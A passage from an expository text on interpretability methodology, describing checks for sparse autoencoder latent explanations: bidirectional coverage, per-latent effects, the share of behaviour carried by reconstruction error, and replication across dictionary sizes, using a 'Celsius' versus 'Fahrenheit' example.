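An author could publish a few figures from this test with any SAE explanation. One is coverage, measured in both directions between the old and new latents. If the three new latents were active on 1,400 tokens in total, they would still cover 95% of the old latent's tokens, but a third of their own tokens would fall outside the old explanation. Running the same removal test on those extra tokens would show whether the explanation should be broader.

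Authors could also report the effect of each new latent separately, and how much it varies across tokens, before giving an average for the group. Even with only the small dictionary, they can check whether removing the old latent raises the probability of the expected token on some inputs and lowers it on others. If it does, the explanation already needs qualifying, and a larger dictionary helps to describe which inputs are the exceptions.

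To estimate how much of a model's behavior depends on the reconstruction error, an author can replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses this set-up to study whether SAEs are faithful. Suppose the model's log-probability for "Celsius" is normally 4.0 higher than for "Fahrenheit", but only 3.0 higher with the reconstruction. Then at least a quarter of the preference depends on something the latents miss. This figure is affected by the encoder's settings. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, even for SAEs trained with a different rule, so whatever the discarded latents carried counts as error.

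The last check is to repeat the analysis with a dictionary of a different size and, as a control, with a dictionary of the original size from a second training run. The author should choose the second size before seeing the results and report that dictionary's L0 and error. For many models this takes little work, because public collections such as Gemma Scope include SAEs of at least two sizes for most layers.

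The number of these checks an explanation needs depends on what it claims. Someone who uses a latent to steer a model can test the steering directly, and a second dictionary would add little. A claim that the model writes "Celsius" because it represents a metric recipe must be checked for coverage and separate effects in a larger dictionary, since a different latent might be the real cause. The share carried by the error matters most for a claim that nothing else in the model contributes.
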